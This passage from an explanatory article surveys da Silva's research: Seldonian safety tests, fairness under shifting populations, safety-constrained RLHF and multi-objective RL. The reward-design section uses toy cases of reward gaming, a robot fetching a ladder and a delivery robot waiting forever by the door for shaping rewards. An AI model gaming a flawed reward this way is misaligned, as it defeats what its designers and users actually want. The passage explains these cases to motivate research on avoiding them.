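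A standard version, without the safety constraint, often chose settings that made hypoglycaemia worse, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian version never did so in 200 trials. It sometimes found an improvement after only a month, and almost always did with six months of data. The safety constraint caused a fairly small delay. The standard version became safe in at least 95% of trials after about 75 days, though a doctor using it would have had no way of knowing when it had reached that point. The Seldonian version began returning changes frequently after 100 to 150 days.

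These results are for one simulated patient. As the researchers point out, one example is enough to show that standard methods can be harmful and that a safer method is practical, but it is little evidence of how often either would be true for other patients. The doctor's range also limited how bad any choice could be, although it included settings that caused frequent hypoglycaemia. Stanford News (2019) reported that the group wasn't ready to test the algorithm on real people. UMass Amherst's *Pioneering AI Research to Address Complex Challenges in Society* (2025) still describes the diabetes results as simulations.

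### Changing populations and delayed effects

The safety test assumes that the held-out data resemble the data the solution will be used on. Suppose a model's predictions are 0.10 grade points too low for women from state schools and 0.02 too high for women from private schools, while its average error for men is zero. If half the women come from each type of school, the gap in average error between men and women is 0.04, within a limit of 0.05. If a new admissions policy raises the share of women from state schools to 80%, the gap grows to 0.076, even though the model hasn't changed.

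*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* is about this problem. Giguere, Blossom Metevier, da Silva, Brun, Thomas and Scott Niekum, another former doctoral student of Barto's, presented it at the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations. If the new mix of groups is known, a test can give more weight to held-out cases from the groups that will become more common. If only a range is known, the test can use the worst mix in that range. Both approaches assume that people within each group stay much the same, so they wouldn't help if the exam itself changed.

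Other papers are about measuring the right harm. Also in 2022, Aline Weber, Metevier, Brun, Thomas and da Silva presented *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness*, on decisions whose effects on people appear later. *Beyond Prediction*, by the same five researchers, is about the real-world consequences of predictions. For example, a lending decision can look fair when it is made but leave a group worse off. Suppose repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If a bank lends more to a disadvantaged group to equalize approval rates, and 70% of the new borrowers repay, the new borrowers' scores fall by an average of 10 points.

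A constraint on later effects is closer to what users care about, but it requires data on what happened after earlier decisions. The data can take years to collect, and by then the population may have changed. Da Silva has worked on this problem with Yash Chandak, Thomas, Brunskill and others. Their 2021 and 2022 papers cover off-policy evaluation, which uses data from one policy to estimate how another would perform. The 2022 paper covers environments that change partly because of the agent's own actions, which goes beyond the changing traffic in his early work.

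### The Seldonian Toolkit

At first, anyone who wanted to use these methods had to write much of the code. In 2023 Austin Hoag, James Kostas, da Silva, Thomas and Brun presented the Seldonian Toolkit, free software for regression, classification and RL. It includes a graphical interface for specifying constraints, an engine that trains and tests solutions, and a library for measuring how much data a method needs and how often it fails. It works with common tools such as PyTorch, so researchers can add a safety test to a neural network.

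According to the *Tutorial E* page, the toolkit supports only quasi-Seldonian algorithms, a sensible choice given how much data the strict versions need. When the developers presented the toolkit, six groups of UMass Amherst graduate students were trying it on different problems. There is little public evidence that hospitals, banks or admissions offices use it. Use in those settings would be a better test of the case for moving the burden to designers, because users there are much less likely to know machine learning than graduate students in computer science.

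### Guarantees for language models

In 2025 Yaswanth Chittepu, Metevier, Niekum, Thomas and others, but not da Silva, applied the Seldonian approach to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They trained models to be helpful while keeping a harm score below a deliberately strict limit, then ran a safety test on them. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the harm score, which came from another model trained on people's judgments. If the score misses a kind of harmful answer, the test will miss it too.

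*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach. Neither da Silva nor Thomas was involved, but co-author Suchi Saria is on the Autonomous Learning Laboratory's list of former undergraduates. The method starts with a policy known to be safe and a newer one that performs better but may be unsafe. It limits how much more likely the new policy can make any action than the safe policy does, and uses data from the safe policy to decide how loose that limit can be. If the evidence is weak, the result stays close to the safe policy, so there is less need to return "No Solution Found".

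Prinster and colleagues tested part of their theory on medical question answering, aiming to limit the share of false claims among those kept in an answer. Their method controlled this share more closely than existing methods while keeping more of the correct claims. The guarantee is weaker than a Seldonian one in one respect. It limits the average risk over all the data sets the method might receive, whereas a Seldonian algorithm also limits how often a data set leads to an unacceptable solution. Their policy method also assumes that the world responds to actions in the same way as before.

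## Several goals, reward design and public statements since 2021

The Autonomous Learning Lab at UMass Amherst works on multi-objective reinforcement learning, which the university explains with the example of a self-driving car. A passenger may want a quick trip when catching a flight and a smooth one on a day out with friends. An ordinary RL algorithm needs a single reward, so the designer has to decide before training how to weigh speed against smoothness. Multi-objective RL scores the goals separately, so the user can choose the balance later.

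Da Silva has done most of his work on this with Lucas Alegre. He supervised Alegre's bachelor's thesis at UFRGS on changing environments, which were also the subject of their 2021 paper on detecting changes. He and Bazzan then supervised Alegre's doctorate from 2021 to 2025, so da Silva still had a doctoral student in Porto Alegre after moving to Amherst. Alegre spent a year at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel under Ann Nowé, who co-wrote several of the papers.

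### Value vectors and preference weights

Suppose the car has learned three policies. A policy's value vector lists the total reward it can expect for each goal, here speed and smoothness. The user's preference weights add up to 1, and the policy's overall value is each total multiplied by its weight, then summed:

| Policy | Value vector | Weights 0.5, 0.5 | Weights 0.8, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.8 |
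|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (10, 2) | 6.0 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| Gentle | (3, 9) | 6.0 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Balanced | (7, 7) | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The balanced policy is best when the weight on speed is between about 0.33 and 0.63. The fast policy is best above that range, and the gentle policy is best below it. If no other policy does better than all three at any choice of weights, they form a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every choice of weights.

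Weights can't express every preference. A policy worth (8, 4) would not come first in this table under any weights, but a passenger who wanted the fastest ride with a smoothness of at least 4 would choose it over the other three. A minimum like this is closer than weights are to the limits that users set for a Seldonian algorithm.

The car can also combine its policies during a trip. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) does this by taking, in each state, the action that the best of the known policies rates highest:

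π(s; w) = the action a with the largest max over i of w · qᵢ(s, a)

Here qᵢ(s, a) is the vector of expected totals from taking action a in state s and then following policy i, and w is the list of weights. Suppose the car starts with the balanced policy, which has an expected total of 7 at equal weights. After earning 3, it reaches a motorway, where the balanced policy would earn another 4 and the fast policy another 5. The car switches to the fast policy and finishes with 8, more than any of its policies would have earned alone. André Barreto and colleagues proved in 2017 that a GPI policy is at least as good as every policy it combines, provided the estimates are accurate.

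### Choosing which preferences to train on

GPI came from research on transfer, in which an agent uses old policies to solve new tasks. In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) showed that this problem is mathematically equivalent to learning with several goals. If a new task's reward is a weighted sum of known features, the task amounts to a new set of weights. They also proved that GPI over a convex coverage set is optimal for every such task, with no further training. The proof is short because the set already contains a best policy for any weights, and GPI can't do worse than that policy. GPI is therefore most useful before the set is complete.

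Their algorithm, SFOLS, builds the set one policy at a time. In the car example, it would first train for speed alone and for smoothness alone, which gives the fast and gentle policies. These are equally good at weights of 0.5 and 0.5, a "corner" where the best known policy changes. The largest possible shortfall is always at a corner, so SFOLS trains there next and finds the balanced policy. This creates new corners at speed weights of about 0.33 and 0.63. SFOLS trains at those too, and stops once it can't improve any corner.

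In a standard test problem, a submarine must balance the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. After SFOLS had learned three policies, GPI could already reproduce every policy in the coverage set. With a simulated two-part robot arm and four targets, SFOLS solved the problem after five policies, while competing methods had not quite matched it after 15. In a third problem, collecting objects in four rooms, a method that trains for the worst-case task performed better for the first five policies, but then stopped improving and SFOLS overtook it.

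SFOLS depends on learning each policy well before moving on, and it can overestimate how much training a new policy will help. With only the fast and gentle policies, it calculates that speed can't exceed 10 and smoothness can't exceed 9, so the value at equal weights can't exceed 9.5. The estimated gain over the current value of 6 is therefore 3.5, but the balanced policy adds only 1.

*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) uses a more cautious estimate. Its method, GPI-LS, calculates how much better GPI would do at each corner than the best single policy. If the best single policy earns 6 at equal weights and GPI would earn 6.6, a gain of 0.6 is certain before any training. GPI-LS trains on the corner with the largest certain gain. The estimate can miss a corner where an entirely new kind of policy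 would help, but this affects only the order of training, because the algorithm eventually tries every remaining corner.

Alegre and colleagues proved that GPI-LS finds a complete coverage set in a finite number of steps if each round of training produces an optimal policy. If each policy is within ε of optimal, the final set is also within ε for all weights. They also adapted an earlier bound on how much the agent can lose before training is complete:

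loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × (r × d + δ)

where r is the largest size of a reward vector, d is the distance from the user's weights to the nearest weights already trained on, and δ is the error in the learned policies. With γ = 0.9, r = 1, d = 0.1 and no error, the loss is at most 2, when the highest possible total is 10. That is a loose guarantee. In the submarine problem and another about a mining cart, the largest loss soon fell almost to zero.

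A second method in the 2023 paper, GPI-PD, also learns a model of the environment and trains on simulated experience, concentrating on situations where GPI shows that the current policy could do better. The researchers tested both methods on a simulated one-legged robot that had to balance forward speed against jumping height. Both did better than PGMORL, which trains a population of six agents, even though each of those agents collected ten times as much experience.

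### Fewer policies and more reliable estimates

A coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of goals, so learning all of it soon becomes impractical. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) looked for a smaller set of policies that could serve the same purpose. Barreto, now at Google DeepMind, and others introduced the option keyboard in 2019. It extends GPI by letting the weights change from state to state. A separate "meta-policy" learns which weights to use in each state, combining the base policies like piano keys in a chord.

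The new algorithm, OKB, starts with one base policy and trains the meta-policy on a selection of tasks. It then looks for tasks where some action would be better than anything the keyboard can produce, learns a new base policy for one of them, and repeats until no such task remains. Alegre and colleagues proved that the result is optimal for every weighted combination of the goals and never needs more base policies than the coverage set has. The proof assumes that training converges fully, which is hard to verify with neural networks.

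In the mining problem, OKB was nearly optimal with two or three base policies. In another test, a robot arm had to move a block, with two to eight target locations as separate goals. As the number of targets grew, OKB's lead over SFOLS widened, even though OKB spent half its training budget on the meta-policy. But its lead over a version that chose tasks at random shrank, because more goals made the keyboard more flexible. Choosing tasks carefully therefore mattered less in problems with many goals, where a small set of base policies is most valuable.

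The keyboard can also handle some tasks that no fixed weights describe, such as collecting every item of one type before touching the other. OKB learned this task faster than a competing method with a similar design, while a standard algorithm that learned from scratch failed. OKB still had to train a new meta-policy for the task, so the transfer was not instant.

All these methods depend on estimates of what each policy will earn. GPI picks the highest estimate, which tends to be too high. Suppose the car's estimates are 8 for overtaking and 6 for staying in its lane, but it has rarely overtaken on such a road. GPI would overtake. If the likely lower limits are 4 for overtaking and 5 for staying, the cautious choice is to stay.

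Alegre, Roijers and colleagues (2026) used such lower limits in place of the estimates in *Generalized policy improvement for efficient and robust multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They also proved tighter bounds on the resulting performance. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Task and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning by Combining Multiple Behaviors*, a 2026 summary of Alegre's thesis by Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, describes these bounds as twice as tight as the best previous ones. Using the lower limits made learning more stable in a version of Super Mario with four conflicting goals and only the screen image as input.

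An earlier method, h-GPI, deals with the same problem by planning. Alegre, Bazzan, Nowé and da Silva presented it at the 2023 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). The agent uses a model of the environment to look h steps ahead and relies on GPI only after that. This reduces the effect of errors in the policies' estimates to γʰ of what it would otherwise be, or about 59% with γ = 0.9 and five steps of planning. But errors in the model matter more, so the best h depends on whether the model or the policies' estimates are more accurate.

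Someone still has to choose the goals or reward ingredients. In 2025 Louis Bagot, Alegre, da Silva and others proposed Successor Clusters, which builds the ingredients automatically. It groups states by the number of steps between them, then predicts how long a policy will spend in each group. With enough good clusters, a weighted sum of these ingredients can approximate any reward that changes smoothly across the environment.

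Most of the evidence for these methods comes from games and simulations. One exception is a 2025 paper by Alegre, Agon Serifi, Ruben Grandia and others, but not da Silva. They trained a single policy for many different weights and used it to make a robot character perform highly dynamic movements. They could adjust the weights after training, so they didn't have to retrain the policy every time they wanted to change how the robot moved.

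The collaboration's software may have been used more widely than its other work. Florian Felten, Alegre, da Silva and others released MO-Gymnasium, a collection of more than 20 test environments, along with implementations of the main algorithms. It is now the official multi-objective part of Gymnasium, the most widely used software for RL experiments. Alegre and colleagues say MO-Gymnasium has thousands of users.

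### When a designer's hints mislead

Separate goals don't help if the rewards are wrong. Scott Niekum, da Silva's colleague at Amherst, gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for every inch it gets off the ground. Its owner wants it to jump, but it may fetch a ladder and climb it instead. Da Silva had published work with Grunitzki and Bazzan on designing rewards in 2017 and 2018, and he returned to the subject at Amherst with his doctoral students.

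Dhawal Gupta led *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023), with Chandak, Jordan, Thomas and Castro da Silva as co-authors. NeurIPS made it a spotlight paper, which Castro da Silva says put it in the top 3% of submissions. The paper is about the extra rewards that designers add when the real reward comes too rarely to learn from. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 for handing over a parcel, which ends the task, and its designer adds 2 for every step it spends near the customer's door. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, waiting by the door forever is worth 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200, twice as much as delivering the parcel.

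The usual remedy, potential-based shaping, rewards changes in progress without altering which policy is best. Gupta and colleagues found that it can still make learning considerably worse. Their method uses an inner loop that trains the robot on a blend of the real reward and the hints, and an outer loop that adjusts the blend based only on the real reward the resulting policy earns. A robot that waits by the door delivers nothing, so the outer loop should give that hint less weight. If the hint is cut to a quarter of its original strength, waiting is worth only 50 and delivery becomes the better choice.

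The outer loop can also adjust the discount rate. Gupta and colleagues proved that a suitable reward and discount can compensate for some biases in the learning algorithm, for instance when it learns from another policy's data without correcting for the difference. They proved only that such a reward exists, and the outer loop still has to find it. In experiments ranging from small problems to complex control tasks, the method performed well with both helpful and harmful hints. It needs more computation than ordinary training. It also assumes that the real reward is right, so it would not stop Niekum's robot, whose real reward was wrong, from climbing the ladder.

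### Learning rewards from people

For a chatbot, nobody can write down the real reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgments of its outputs. Typically, people compare two answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r so that the chance of someone preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The chatbot then learns to write answers with high scores. RLHF first became popular for simulated robots and Atari games. Shreyas Chaudhari led *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review that da Silva co-wrote, on what changes when the same method has to serve language models. Most of the criticism concerns the reward model:

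- **Sparse feedback.** People can judge only a tiny fraction of the possible questions and answers, so the reward model has to guess the rest.
- **Incorrect generalization.** Some of those guesses are wrong, and training can steer the chatbot towards answers whose scores are too high.
- **Misspecification.** The form of the reward model may be unable to represent what people want.

The last problem would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. The reward model then scores short answers about 0.41 higher, so a chatbot that maximizes the score will always write short ones. The 40% never get the long answers they prefer, even though every judgment was honest and the model fitted the judgments perfectly. Multi-objective methods could keep length as a separate goal and let each user set its weight, but someone would first have to notice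 that users disagree about length.

*Which Rewards Matter?* (2025), by Chaudhari, da Silva and others, is about which part of an agent's experience people should label with rewards when there is only enough money to label a fraction of it. The researchers compared simple rules with strategies that use additional feedback about performance to learn beforehand what to label. The simple rules use information available without the missing rewards, such as how often the agent visits each state, or partial estimates of value.

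The most useful labels either guided the agent along the best path or helped it recover after leaving that path. The delivery robot would need labels on the route to the door and also on the side streets where it might take a wrong turn, because otherwise one mistake could leave it without guidance. Good selection strategies produced nearly optimal policies with far fewer labels than full labelling needs. However, the best path is unknown until the agent has learned the task, so the simple rules have to approximate it, while the pre-trained strategies need extra feedback, which also takes resources to collect.

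### Public statements on AI, jobs and education

Da Silva's main public comments on the future of AI are in an article UMass Amherst published in March 2025, after Barto and Sutton won the Turing Award. His college republished it in June. He said he was surprised that people took so long to recognize that RL was something new, with real uses. He expects companies to find it very profitable, because they can use it for "any type of decision now made by humans".

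He also expects RL to make small, adaptable robots practical in businesses and homes, unlike today's large factory robots, which do simple, repetitive work. He thinks robots will gradually replace employees in many jobs, which will save companies money and probably put many people out of work, but will also create new kinds of jobs. He gave no dates or numbers and didn't say whether the new jobs would make up for the lost ones, so the forecast is hard to test. The part about robots is closest to his own research. The claim about decisions goes further, since a company also needs a reward that captures what it wants, and his work with Gupta and Chaudhari is largely about how hard it is to design one.

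The same article mentions a 2023 statement, signed by Niekum, that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Da Silva doesn't comment on extinction risk or regulation in the article.

Da Silva wants students to understand the theory behind reinforcement learning and to think about why its methods work, so that they can find gaps in earlier research and challenge the field's assumptions. He hopes some of them will follow Barto and Sutton in finding "qualitatively novel approaches to AI" that go beyond small improvements to existing methods.
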